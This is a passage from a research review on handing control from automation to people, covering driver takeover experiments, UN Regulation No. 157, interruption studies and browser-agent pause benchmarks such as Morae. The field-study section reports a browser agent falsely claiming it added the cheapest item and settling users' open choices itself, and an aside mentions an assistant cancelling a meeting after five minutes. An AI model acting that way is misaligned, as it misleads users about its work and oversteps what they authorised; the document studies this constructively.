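Predicting how long a driver will need is the harder part. Ayoub and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the meta-analysis data and got the best results with 7 of the 18 variables. But it predicts the average for a group in an experiment, whereas a car has to predict the time that one particular driver will need. An earlier model that Gold and colleagues built from 753 takeovers was typically off by 0.81 seconds when they tested it on other studies. In the Delft experiment, even the best model was off by about 1.1 seconds for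 individual takeovers, and it used answers that drivers gave after each takeover, which a car would not have when it issued the request. Any time buffer therefore has to allow for errors in the prediction.

Two-stage warnings rely less on prediction. An early signal lets the driver put the phone down and look up without having to act, and a later one asks for the takeover. This resembles the planning models in which the system requests a person's attention before transferring control. Liang and colleagues compare the early stage to a comfort buffer, when drivers feel less stressed because they don't have to do anything yet. But they also cite an experiment in which drivers were most satisfied with a seven-second interval and turned more of their attention to their other task when it was nine seconds.

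### Trust before and after a takeover

A takeover request might reduce trust because it reminds the driver that the car has limits. In *Prior Familiarization With Takeover Requests Affects Drivers' Takeover Performance and Automation Trust*, Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems (2017) asked drivers how much they trusted the automation before and after a simulator drive with two takeovers. One group received no preparation for the requests, while the others read a description, practised, or did both.

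Trust rose in all four groups over the drive. The unprepared drivers trusted the system most, both before and after. Preparation improved performance mainly in the first of the two takeovers. The drivers with the most trust were therefore the least ready for the first takeover, so a high trust score did not indicate a good handoff.

Because Hergeth and colleagues compared trust only at the start and end, they could have missed a short-lived drop. In two simulator experiments, Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2020), in *The More You Know*, asked drivers to rate their trust repeatedly during the drive. In the first experiment, every driver experienced a takeover request and some also experienced a malfunction. Trust fell after the takeover and after the malfunction, but it recovered as the car continued to drive without error, and it grew over the drive as a whole.

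In the second experiment, Kraus and colleagues gave some drivers fuller information about the system, including its limits, before they set off. Knowing the limits in advance prevented the drop in trust that the other drivers showed after the malfunction. The experiment did not test whether an explanation after the failure would work as well.

Preparing drivers lowered their trust in one study and protected it in the other. These findings are compatible because someone who has learned what a system can't do starts with lower expectations and then has less reason to revise them. The link between trust ratings and behaviour is less clear, since a driver may report high trust in a questionnaire and still glance at the road every few seconds. Trust may also recover differently after a frightening moment on a motorway than after one uneventful half hour in a simulator.

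### Expected requests and simulated crashes

Because drivers know that nobody can get hurt in a simulator, they may react more calmly or take less care than they would on a road. Gomaa and colleagues thought their participants' quick reactions showed that they took the task seriously, but people also react quickly when they treat the task as a game of reflexes.

A bigger problem is that participants know the request is coming. In the Delft experiment, it came within a minute of each start, nine times in a row, after a practice drive, and drivers had been told to respond immediately. The researchers discarded 16 takeovers because drivers had taken control before the request or forgotten to press the button that switched modes. In the experiment with 4, 8 and 12 seconds, someone told the driver to start the other task about a minute before each request. This instruction was a kind of early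 warning, and Gomaa and colleagues acknowledge that some participants could roughly predict when the request would come.

Drivers respond faster once they have been through a takeover, and Hergeth and colleagues found that preparation mattered most for the first one. A study that begins with a practice drive and averages over nine takeovers therefore measures people when they are most prepared. The volunteers also tend to be well suited to the test. Those in Gomaa and colleagues' time-budget study were 25 years old on average, and almost half had used a simulator before. The Delft researchers accepted only people who could drive without glasses.

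All of these conditions probably shorten takeover times, so 2.72 seconds is closer to what a prepared person can do than to what designers should expect on the road. The Delft drivers had been looking away from the road for a minute at most. A driver's first real request might come after weeks without one, an hour into a journey, when they are tired and absorbed in a film.

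## Road data, vehicle rules and the limits of the driving comparison

Drivers in a simulator wait for a request to take over. On real roads, many takeovers happen without one, because at Level 2 the driver has to watch the road and decide when to step in. These drivers are more like Mara when she watches the agent work and grabs the mouse than like someone answering an agent's request.

### Takeovers on real roads

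Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. The recordings come from cars fitted with openpilot, an add-on driving system. In about two-thirds of them, openpilot only kept the log while the manufacturer's system drove. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the system switched off, with video of the road and data on speed, pedals and steering.

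In about 60% of the clips, the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for something like a red light. Wang and Zhou excluded these and other unclear cases, which left 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another car. When the team relabelled 325 clips without looking at the original labels, 79.4% of the new labels matched.

Simulator studies usually measure response time from the takeover request. Many of these drivers received no request, and a log can't show when a driver first noticed a problem. Wang and Zhou therefore timed the driver's first braking or steering relative to the moment the system switched off, which the log does record. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and the order is partly a result of the cars' design, since pressing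 the brake commonly turns the assistance off.

The 0.08 seconds therefore can't be compared with simulator takeover times, which include noticing the request and deciding what to do. The road data don't measure that period, so they can be compared with simulator results only on what the car does once the person has control.

In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds, but a quarter lasted more than five.

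A lower minimum time to collision after the switch doesn't mean that taking over made things worse, because it is close to inevitable when the gap is still closing. If neither car changes speed, the time to collision falls by one second every second. Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, so it is eight seconds from a collision. If the driver's braking takes half a second to have any effect, the time to collision drops to 7.5 seconds however well she drives. What would have happened if the system had stayed on can't be known from the data.

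Wang and Zhou also asked what leads drivers to step in. They fitted a model to how drivers braked after taking over, then used it to calculate how a person would have handled the approach before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted a person would. This fits the idea that people intervene when automation departs from what they would have done, but including this difference improved predictions only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

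The researchers also reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, and in 323 of them the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video but was missing from the logged signals, or appeared in them late or incorrectly. The logs don't show what the manufacturer's system had detected. If it had missed the vehicle too, it couldn't have warned the driver, just as an agent can't ask for help with a problem it hasn't recognised.

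Takeover times from real cars aren't necessarily longer than those from simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* calculates an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably testing the cars and watching the road, while many simulator drivers were busy with something else. The difference may come from what the drivers were doing rather than from being on a real road.

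### The handoff in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out a handoff for drivers who don't have to watch the road. It covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, where the system drives for extended periods without driver input. The first version took effect in January 2021 and limited the system to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but only cars that can change lanes during an emergency stop may exceed 60 km/h.

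The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough that it can stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car must issue it when it detects the problem.

| Time since the demand began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
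| 0 seconds | Show a visual warning with a sound or a vibration, and suspend films and other activities on its built-in screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalate the warning and include one that the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin the minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver hasn't taken over |

The car keeps driving throughout this period. It may slow down but is not normally allowed to stop. After a severe failure, it may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately.

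During the manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane. The driver can still take over while this is happening. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the car can't move again without the driver's input.

At a motorway speed of 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. It needs about another 160 metres to stop at the regulation's normal braking limit of 4 m/s², so it has to issue the demand more than half a kilometre before a planned event.

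When a driver takes hold of the wheel, the system must also confirm that they are attentive before the demand ends, for example by checking that their eyes are on the road ahead or the mirrors. A driver can also take control by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The gaze check is meant to distinguish a driver who is ready from one who has only made a first movement, but a driver can look at the road without understanding the traffic.

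The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available before it needs them. The car must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or undoes the seat belt. It must also monitor signs of availability, such as blinking and head movements. If it detects fewer than two kinds of sign in 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue the demand. The ten-second minimum is meant for someone who is awake and in the driver's seat.

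In June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a UN official expected them to enter into force in January 2027. The new UN regulation, No. 185, doesn't appear to replace No. 157, since the Council of the EU's agenda for the June meeting listed amendments to No. 157 alongside the new regulation.

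One of the leaders of the drafting group said that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail criteria. His description appears in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The requirement for a fallback is also spreading. China published a mandatory standard in July 2026 that, GlobalAutoRegs reports, requires a Level 3 car to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if the person fails to take over. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

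### What carries over to a browser

Nobody seems to have tested whether driving results predict how people take over from a browser agent, so the case for applying them rests on reasoning rather than experiments.

The time budgets from driving don't carry over because they depend on the car's speed and its distance to a hazard, and a booking page has neither. Even in driving, takeover times vary widely in noncritical situations. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which they ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Mara might take two hours because she is in a meeting with her phone off. An agent that gave her ten seconds and then acted alone would repeat the mistake of the Friday assistant that cancelled a meeting after five minutes.

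Some web tasks do have deadlines, though they usually allow minutes or more.

| Deadline | What Mara loses if she is late | What the agent can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| One-time code | The code, though she can usually request another | Have the code sent only after she has replied |
| Held ticket | The seat, and perhaps the fare | Reach her before reserving it |
| Session expiry | The login and perhaps a half-completed form | Keep a record of what it entered, apart from secrets |
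| Auction | The item | Ask in advance for her highest bid |

Of these cases, an auction with a fixed closing time is the most like a road hazard, because it ends whether or not she is ready. If she arrives with 20 seconds left, she may bid before checking the delivery charge, much as the simulator drivers who had less time checked their surroundings less.

The difference between a first response and readiness probably carries over to agents, since Mara can click "Take over" before she knows which train the agent chose. The best driving evidence for this is the experiment with animated clips of traffic, because it measured understanding directly. The road data support it less well, since part of the delay is the time a car takes to slow down, which has no equivalent on a web page. An agent's application could adapt the regulation's attentiveness check, for instance by asking Mara to pick the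 travel date before it enables the payment button. It is unknown whether that would catch mistakes or become another step that users click through.

Distraction should matter too, because it affects the person and not the vehicle. But driving studies treat the other activity as something the driver puts aside, and the regulation requires the film to be switched off. Mara, however, has a report to finish. Even if the handoff goes perfectly, she may lose ten minutes of concentration, which driving researchers have no reason to measure.

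The regulation's most useful idea for software may be its fallback. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops, makes its condition visible and waits for a person to restart it, rather than continuing towards the destination on its best guess. Similarly, an agent could leave the ticket unbought, save the details and tell Mara what it didn't do. The agent could also use the rule for planned events to decide when to ask. If the hold on a seat expires at 10:10 and the agent needs one minute to save its work, it has to ask by 10:04 to give Mara at least five minutes to answer.

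Stopping isn't always harmless, however. Suppose the agent is exchanging Mara's ticket by cancelling the 8:10 and then buying the 8:40. If it stops between the two steps, she has no ticket. It should either buy the new ticket first or make sure she is available before it cancels the old one.

Handing back control is harder in software than in a car. A car can require someone to be in the driver's seat, but Mara may close her laptop and go home. She may have three agents running, and if two ask for her at once, she may approve a hotel when she meant to approve a train. A driver who looks up from a film sees a road and familiar controls, while Mara may be looking at a page she has never seen, on a site she didn't choose, with fields the agent filled in.

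Unlike a driver, the user can usually read the page twice, go back a step or ask the agent what it did, and nobody will be hurt while she thinks.

### How far to rely on driving results

Driving research is worth taking seriously because no other field has measured as many handoffs from automation to a person who was doing something else. The problems it documents, such as slow recovery of context and hasty action under pressure, come from limits of human attention that also apply outside driving. Designers of agents also have to choose warnings and fallbacks now, before anyone has run hundreds of experiments on browsers.

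However, nearly everything those experiments measure depends on a moving vehicle. Steering angles and times to collision have no counterpart on a booking page, and without them the experiments may offer little more than the advice to give people time and tell them what is happening. Participants are also already in the driver's seat when the experiments begin, so the results leave out what may be the longest delay for an agent's user, the time before she sees the message. Driving is also a practised skill, while checking someone else's half-completed form mostly takes reading and judgement.

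The objections rule out borrowing any number from driving, including the regulation's ten seconds. They are weaker against borrowing its methods of measuring errors separately from speed, counting missed requests, and looking at the slowest people as well as the average. To test directly whether the driving findings transfer, researchers could give people a half-completed booking with the wrong date, vary the time before the session expires, and record when they first click and whether they pay for the wrong day. If people with less time clicked sooner and missed the wrong date more often, the main simulator result would hold for a stationary web page.

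## Interruption experiments on how people resume work

When the agent asks for the code from Mara's bank, she is halfway through a sentence in her report. She has to work out what is on the booking page and then return to the report. Driving research doesn't cover this return to earlier work, but psychologists have studied interrupted tasks since the 1920s. Their experiments on computer work often measure how quickly people resume what they were doing.

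Bailey, Konstan and Carlis (2001) noted that automated programs that need input typically request it immediately, whatever the user is doing. In *The Effects of Interruptions on Task Performance, Annoyance, and Anxiety*, they tested the effects of such interruptions on 50 people.

Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, distinguish between resumption lag and interruption lag. The resumption lag is how long a person takes to restart a task after returning to it. The interruption lag is the time between the alert and the start of the interrupting task. If Mara's phone buzzes at 10:00:00 and she finishes her sentence before opening a booking at 10:00:15, her interruption lag is 15 seconds.

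### What happens to a suspended goal

Altmann and Trafton (2002) developed the memory-for-goals theory, which explains why resuming takes time. A goal here is an intention to do something, such as "add the March figures to the table". Each goal has a level of activation, which rises when the person thinks of it and falls while they think of other things. The most active goal at a given moment determines what the person does next. Trafton and colleagues approximate activation as

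ln(n / √T)

where n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal and T is the time since they formed it. They consider the formula reasonable for periods of up to a few tens of seconds.

Suppose Mara decides to add the March figures and thinks of this four times in four seconds. The goal's activation is ln(4/2), or 0.69. She then spends 32 seconds on the bank's page without thinking about the report, and its activation falls to ln(4/6), or −0.41. Her latest goal on the bank's page, which she formed four seconds ago and has also retrieved four times, is at 0.69, well above the report goal, so she retrieves the bank goal instead. If she had rehearsed the report goal four more times in four more seconds before she left, its activation would now be about 0.24, and the gap between the two goals would be less than half as large.

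The older goal has to get the rest of its activation from a cue, which is something Mara sees and associates with that goal, such as the half-written sentence. According to the theory, she can't retrieve the older goal without a cue, because the newer goal has had less time to decay.

Hodgetts and Jones (2006) tested the theory by interrupting people solving simple puzzles. The longer a goal had been suspended, the longer people took to retrieve it, as the theory predicts. They also took longer after a more complex interruption, which decay over time alone doesn't explain. Approving a payment with a fingerprint should therefore disturb Mara's report less than sorting out a confusing seat map, even if both take a minute.

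### A few seconds' warning

Trafton and colleagues tested whether people use a warning before an interruption to prepare to resume their task. Seventeen employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory played a planning game in which they equipped tanks with fuel and munitions. Over three 20-minute sessions, a radar-like display interrupted the game 30 times, and each time they spent about 30 seconds classifying objects on it as hostile or neutral. Eight of the employees saw a small window flash up eight seconds before each interruption, and their keyboard and mouse then stopped working. The other nine had no warning. Before the game returned, the software moved the cursor to a corner and deactivated every window, so that neither could show people where they had been.

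All participants thought aloud, so the researchers could count how often they prepared. Those who got a warning prepared for 13.5 of the 30 interruptions on average, compared with 3.1 for those who didn't. Participants mostly prepared by telling themselves what to do next, and 79% of all such remarks referred to something visible on the screen.

In the first session, the eight-second warning shortened the resumption lag by about four seconds, so it took more time than it saved. There was no reliable difference in the second or third session, because the people without a warning had become faster. Trafton and colleagues suggest that a warning of one or two seconds would work as well, but they derived this from the theory and didn't test it.

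A warning before an interruption may help more when people can't easily look up where they were. Morgan, Patrick and Tiley, in *Improving the effectiveness of an interruption lag by inducing a memory-based strategy*, gave people five seconds' warning in a copying task and varied how much effort it took to see the original. When seeing it took the most effort, people with a warning resumed more of the interrupted trials and carried out more steps correctly from memory.

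An ordinary notification gives Mara time to prepare, provided it doesn't cover her report. But a notification that counts down to when the bank's code expires could distract her from preparing. Trafton and colleagues tried a countdown in pilot tests and dropped it because people watched the numbers instead of preparing. The agent could instead state once that the code expires at 10:05.

### Interrupting between subtasks

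People should also recover faster if the interruption comes when they have little to remember. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, looked for such moments in three office tasks. They had earlier divided each task into steps and measured the pupils of people doing it, since pupils widen with mental effort. Bailey and Iqbal, in *Understanding Changes in Mental Workload during Execution of Goal-Directed Tasks*, used the same measure to test an older idea that mental effort falls at the boundaries between subtasks. Because any task has many such boundaries, the 2005 experiment compared those with the least and the most effort.

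| Task | Boundary with the least effort | Boundary with the most effort |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two routes | After completing the second route, before choosing one | Between recalling a figure and entering it |
| Editing a document | After the last edit, before saving | Between placing the cursor and typing |
| Filing emails | After filing one email, before starting the next | Between selecting an email and dragging it |

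Twelve people did the tasks while an experimenter watched their screens from another computer and interrupted them with a news article that needed a title. They took an average of 2.06 seconds to resume after interruptions at the low-effort boundaries, 6.69 seconds at the high-effort boundaries, and 5.66 seconds at random moments. The low-effort boundaries were usually only a few seconds away, so a program wouldn't have to delay its message for long.

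Participants also rated interruptions at low-effort moments as less annoying than those at the other two kinds of moment, but the differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Iqbal and Bailey nevertheless say that well-timed interruptions caused less annoyance. The experiment didn't measure errors, so it can't show whether the people who resumed faster also resumed correctly.

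Iqbal and Bailey (2006), in *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, tried to predict the resumption lag from the structure of the task because few offices have eye trackers. Their approach still requires knowing what the user is doing, and an agent confined to a browser can't see Mara's word processor. The operating system might be better able to hold the agent's notification until she finishes a paragraph.

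In a real office, the result may even reverse. *Resumption Lag at Interruptible Timing might not be short in Actual Environment* examined interruptions that arrived as people switched between applications. People took longer to resume after interruptions at the switches where they found being interrupted more acceptable. Perhaps someone who has just finished a piece of work feels no hurry to start the next. If so, a long resumption lag can mean that the person was free to take a break, and a designer who only tried to shorten the lag might choose worse moments to interrupt.

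### What people do after an alert

In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computer activity of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks. Participants received an average of 4.3 email alerts and 3.2 instant-message alerts an hour during their main work.

| | Email | Instant message |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed by a switch within 15 seconds | 41% | 71% |
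| Average time before opening any suspended application | 9 min 33 s | 8 min |
| Further time before resuming work, after an immediate switch | 16 min 33 s | 10 min 58 s |

Iqbal and Horvitz counted work as resumed once the person had spent more than 15 seconds in the suspended application. A minority of very long absences raises the averages. After 27% of alerts, people were two hours into this last stage and still hadn't resumed work in the window they had just been using.

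These delays last minutes, while those in the laboratory last seconds, because the office workers had to decide to go back to their task, and many did other things first. In an experiment, the original task reappears on the screen and the participant's job is to continue it. While away from their main task, the office workers opened emails at about seven times their earlier rate. Mara may likewise enter the bank's code and then read the news because the browser is already open.

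We can't tell from the log how much of this time the alerts caused. Someone who switches to email within two seconds may have been about to take a break anyway. This affects the earlier rule on when an agent should hand over a step. In that example, an interruption delayed the user by 1.5 minutes, and the agent had to ask when its chance of error was above 10.5%. If an interruption delays Mara by ten minutes, the threshold rises to 53%, and the agent should hardly ever ask about a mistake that takes 20 minutes to fix.

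People took longer to return to a window when other windows covered more than three-quarters of it than when at least three-quarters of it was visible. This fits the theory that cues help people retrieve a goal, but another explanation is that people may have kept the windows they planned to return to in view. Several participants said in interviews that seeing their work on the main display prompted them to return to it. An agent that opens a full-screen browser would cover Mara's report, while a small window or a request on her phone would leave it visible.

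The evidence that people tidy up before they switch is weaker. Iqbal and Horvitz report that the rate at which people finished paragraphs rose from 0.78 a minute to 12.8 a minute just before an immediate switch to email. But those switches took about two seconds, so the higher rate amounts to less than one finished paragraph for every two alerts. They also conclude that people who switched immediately seldom prepared for their return.

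Resumption lag doesn't capture cases where people never resume the interrupted task. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit who broke off their preflight checklist to take new instructions from air traffic control. They didn't go back to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position, and crashed.

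### Four ways to deliver an interruption

McFarlane compares four methods, which differ in what determines when the interruption begins. With immediate interruption, the agent's page would replace Mara's report as soon as the agent needed her. With negotiated interruption, the agent would announce that it needed her, and she would choose whether and when to respond. With mediated interruption, another program would judge when she was free and hold the request until then. With scheduled interruption, the agent would save its questions for fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

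He tested the methods on 36 people with a game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch characters jumping from a building. In each 4.5-minute round, 80 small matching questions interrupted the game, blocking the player's view while it kept running. In the negotiated version, a question flashed up for 0.15 seconds and the player pressed a key to open it. The mediated version held questions back while many characters were in the air, and the scheduled version showed them every 25 seconds.

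The choice of method affected all nine of McFarlane's measures, including how many characters people caught and how many questions they answered wrongly. Negotiated interruption gave the best results overall. One participant, for example, caught 80 of 118 characters without interruptions, 65 with negotiated interruptions and 46 with immediate ones. People dealt with the questions slightly sooner under immediate interruption, so McFarlane prefers it only where small delays are critical. People caught no more characters with mediated interruption than with immediate interruption, but McFarlane's mediator was a simple rule, and a program that estimated the player's workload more accurately might do better.

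Choosing the moment was especially valuable in this game because the game never paused. Mara can pause her work on the report, so she has less to gain from choosing when to be interrupted. Negotiation also depends on people using the choice. Everyone in Iqbal and Horvitz's study could ignore alerts, and the researchers concluded that people prefer to control when they switch. Yet participants went to 71% of instant-message alerts within 15 seconds.

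### Resuming a conversation with an agent

*Souffleur* (Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist, 2026) measured how people return to a voice conversation with an AI agent after an interruption. The 48 participants talked with the agent on their own phones, either planning something or reflecting on their week. Half saw an ordinary chat transcript, and half saw the Souffleur display, which reduces the conversation to a few topic headings, each with a short line on what the person has decided or left open. Between two and three and a half minutes in, a game of tic-tac-toe took over the screen for 60 to 74 seconds. The researchers had instructed the agent not to recap or speak first afterwards.

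The median resumption lag was 2.9 seconds with the transcript and 3.3 seconds with Souffleur, which was not a reliable difference. In 38 of the 39 conversations that the researchers could analyse, the first words after the game were on the same topic as the last words before it. In a stricter check by a language model, 33 of the 39 people counted as having continued the topic.

The result doesn't show that the two displays are equally good, because a study of this size could detect only large differences. The lag data also exclude seven people who ended the conversation instead of resuming it, six of whom had used Souffleur. Excluding them may have made Souffleur look better than it was.

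Wolter and colleagues think resuming was easy for everyone because the break was short, the conversation usually had only two topics, and people had been taking part in it moments earlier. Only eight of 46 people said they had looked at the screen to help them resume. Six of those eight had the transcript, where they could reread the last messages. Souffleur showed at most the final sentence or 14 words of the last turn, and the researchers recommend keeping the latest exchange readable in full.

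People could continue a conversation without remembering much of it. Their summaries afterwards included about a quarter of its main points. Some may have kept their summaries short, but resuming smoothly is still poor evidence that someone remembers the whole conversation.

### Entering work that the agent did

A handoff interrupts Mara's report and also brings her into a booking that the agent has been working on without her. Warnings, well-chosen moments and visible windows can reduce the disruption to her report, because they help her store or retrieve her own goal. They do little to help her take over the booking. Participants in these experiments mostly returned to work they had been doing themselves, even if only for a few minutes.

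In the memory-for-goals formula, n, the number of times a person has thought about something, is at least one for the report. Mara has never thought about the agent's decision to book the 8:40, so n is zero, the formula gives no value, and a cue has nothing to activate. She does remember asking for the cheapest train on Friday morning, and a reminder can bring that back, but the agent has to tell her what it decided.

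A cue that works well in her own document can therefore fail on a page the agent was working on. A cursor where she left it in her report reminds her of the sentence she was writing, but a cursor in the bank's empty box only shows her where to type. She can't tell from it that the agent has picked Saturday.

Breakpoints may still help if the agent looks for them in its own work as well as in Mara's. An agent that stops halfway through a form has to explain which fields it has filled in. If it stops at the railway's review page, which shows the date, train and price together, Mara has less to reconstruct. The agent may reach that page while she is in the middle of a calculation, but if the site holds the fare long enough, it can wait there until she has finished.

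## Tests of whether agents pause at the right step

An agent can wait at the review page for Mara only if it recognises that it needs her. Researchers test this by giving agents tasks in which someone has already marked where the user has a choice to make. Peng and colleagues built such a test from their week-long field study with four blind or low-vision people.

### What the field study found

The participants typed 638 different requests to a browser agent. Of these, 22 were greetings or compliments, 12 were questions about what a site could do, and 28 asked for something impossible, such as booking a hotel on Target's shopping website. The other 576 were feasible tasks on 40 websites and applications. The agent failed to finish 92 of them and reported 484 as complete. Two annotators checked those reports against the screenshots and logs.

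| What happened in the 484 tasks | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did what the user asked | 189 | 39% |
| The agent made a clear mistake | 113 | 23% |
| The agent settled a choice the user had left open | 182 | 38% |

In one clear mistake, the agent claimed to have added the cheapest item to the cart without sorting the results by price. A more capable model would avoid many such mistakes, but it still wouldn't know which flavour of water a user wants.

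The annotators agreed closely on which tasks needed the user's input, but they were judging on the user's behalf. A user who only wanted cheap sparkling water may have been content with whichever bottle the agent picked, but the task still appears as a failure in the table.

Participants had good reason to want the agent despite its errors. In follow-up sessions, they completed 40% of tasks with the agent, compared with 25% using only a screen reader, and each task took about a fifth as long with the agent.

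### How Morae decides whether to pause

Morae is a modified version of the agent from the field study, running on GPT-4o. At each step, the model receives the user's request, a screenshot, a simplified copy of the page's code and a record of its earlier actions. It then works through this procedure:

1. It plans its next actions and picks out the critical ones. These either apply something the user asked for, such as sorting by price, or reveal details it needs in order to tell whether there is a choice. It carries these out first.
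2. It writes questions to itself about possible ambiguities and answers them. The possible answers are "yes", "no", "unanswerable and proceed" and "not important and proceed". A single "yes" marks the step as ambiguous.
3. If the step is ambiguous, it checks whether it has recorded enough detail for the user to make an informed choice. It pauses if it has, and gathers more information if it hasn't. If nothing is ambiguous, it continues with its plan.

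Suppose a user on Target's website asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water. Searching and sorting by price are critical actions, because if the agent asked the user to choose before sorting, it might offer drinks that aren't the cheapest. After sorting, the agent checks whether several products fit the request and finds three flavours at the same lowest price. If the results page shows flavours but no ratings, it opens the product pages to collect the ratings. Then it plays a tone and displays a short form listing the three drinks with their flavours and ratings. The user picks one, and the agent adds it to the cart.

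An agent following the same procedure for Mara would compare the Friday fares, find two trains at £38 and open the ticket conditions before asking her a question. Its question would then mention that the 8:10 is non-refundable.

The procedure depends on one model to write the questions and answer them. If the model doesn't write a question about whether a ticket is refundable, the remaining steps can't make up for the omission. It can also classify a question as unimportant without the user seeing it. Peng and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no decision with a score and setting a lower threshold for payments than for scrolling, which would bring Morae closer to the expected-utility rule.

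### The test on 256 tasks

Peng and colleagues used 54 of the 182 tasks with an open choice to design the procedure and kept the other 128 for testing. They added 128 tasks that needed no input. For each task, they recorded the correct sequence of steps and, where there was a choice, the step at which the agent should pause. On average, a task took 5.4 steps and the pause came at step 3.8. They ran every task three times with each of five methods and averaged the results.

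A task that needed a pause counted as a success only if the agent stopped at exactly the marked step, and any other task counted only if the agent finished it without stopping.

| Method | Success, pause needed | Success, no pause needed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pause when unsure, with three examples | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| Questions written once, at the start | 32.3% | 25.0% | 30.2% | 40.8% |
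| New questions at every step | 41.1% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 57.9% |
| Morae: new questions at every step, critical actions first | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |

With the plain instruction, the agent made fewer than one in five of the necessary pauses. When new questions were written at every step, it made far more of them, but two-thirds of its pauses were wrong. Doing the critical actions first almost doubled precision and improved recall. Peng and colleagues built all four versions on the same model and underlying agent, so this comparison is good evidence for the procedure itself.

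The comparison with Operator is less clear. Morae succeeded on 55.2% of tasks and Operator on 53.1%, a difference of about five tasks that could easily be chance. Morae did better on tasks that needed a pause and worse on those that didn't. The published percentages imply that Morae stopped in about 49 of the 128 tasks needing no pause, and Operator in about 28. Morae's designers had also studied other requests from the same four people, while OpenAI had not.

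Precision also depends on the share of tasks that need a pause, which was half in this test. If only one in ten tasks needed a pause and Morae's error rates stayed the same, it would interrupt so many of the others that only about one in six of its pauses would be right.

The strict scoring can penalise behaviour that users would accept. If an agent asked "Any flavour you prefer?" before searching, the question would count as an unnecessary pause, even though the answer might settle which flavour to buy. An agent that put the lemon water in the cart and then mentioned two other flavours at the same price would be marked as having missed a pause, even though the user could still swap it.

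### Ten people using Morae

In a second study, ten blind or low-vision people tried Morae, Operator and the original agent in two-hour video calls. With each agent, they attempted nine tasks in an online shop, a calendar and a document editor. The order of the agents varied between participants.

| Average per participant | Original agent | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, of nine | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
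| Choices that matched the person's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Time spent on a task | 56 s | 87 s | 129 s |
| Usefulness, rated from 1 to 7 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

All ten participants preferred Morae, even though it took about 50% longer than Operator. They spent much of the extra time reading the options and choosing between them, which they valued. They also had nothing else to do during the study, whereas the same pause would have interrupted someone who had gone back to working on a report.

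The study can't show how much of Morae's advantage came from pausing at the right moment, because Morae also made sounds when it clicked or typed and presented choices in a form that screen readers could handle. Operator streamed images of a remote browser that screen readers could not read, so participants had trouble checking what it had done.

One participant said she was comfortable letting the agent work alone but expected others to want more pauses, and suggested letting each user set how often it pauses. A test that accepts only one correct pause per task can't account for these different preferences.

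### The user as a member of Magentic-UI's team

Morae looks for choices at every step. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that normally turns to the user only after its own attempts have failed. Its lead agent, the Orchestrator, draws up a plan, assigns each step to another agent and checks progress. The other agents include one that operates a browser, one that writes code and one that handles files.

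The user is also on the team, as an agent called UserProxy. The Orchestrator chooses among team members by reading a short description of what each can do. The user's description lists clarifying the task, solving CAPTCHAs and helping when the team is stuck. It also includes an instruction to "do your best to complete the task with other agents" before asking for help. A developer can make the system ask more or less often by editing this description.

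Mozannar and colleagues had no data on when an interruption would have been right, so they chose the wording by trying the system out. The rule suits a CAPTCHA, where the browser agent fails and the user can help, but it is a poor fit for Mara's choice between two trains, because the agent can buy either ticket without failing.

When the system asks only after failing, the request also comes late. In a separate test on live websites, its successful runs took a median of about two minutes and its unsuccessful runs about four. The user may have turned to something else by the time the system gives up.

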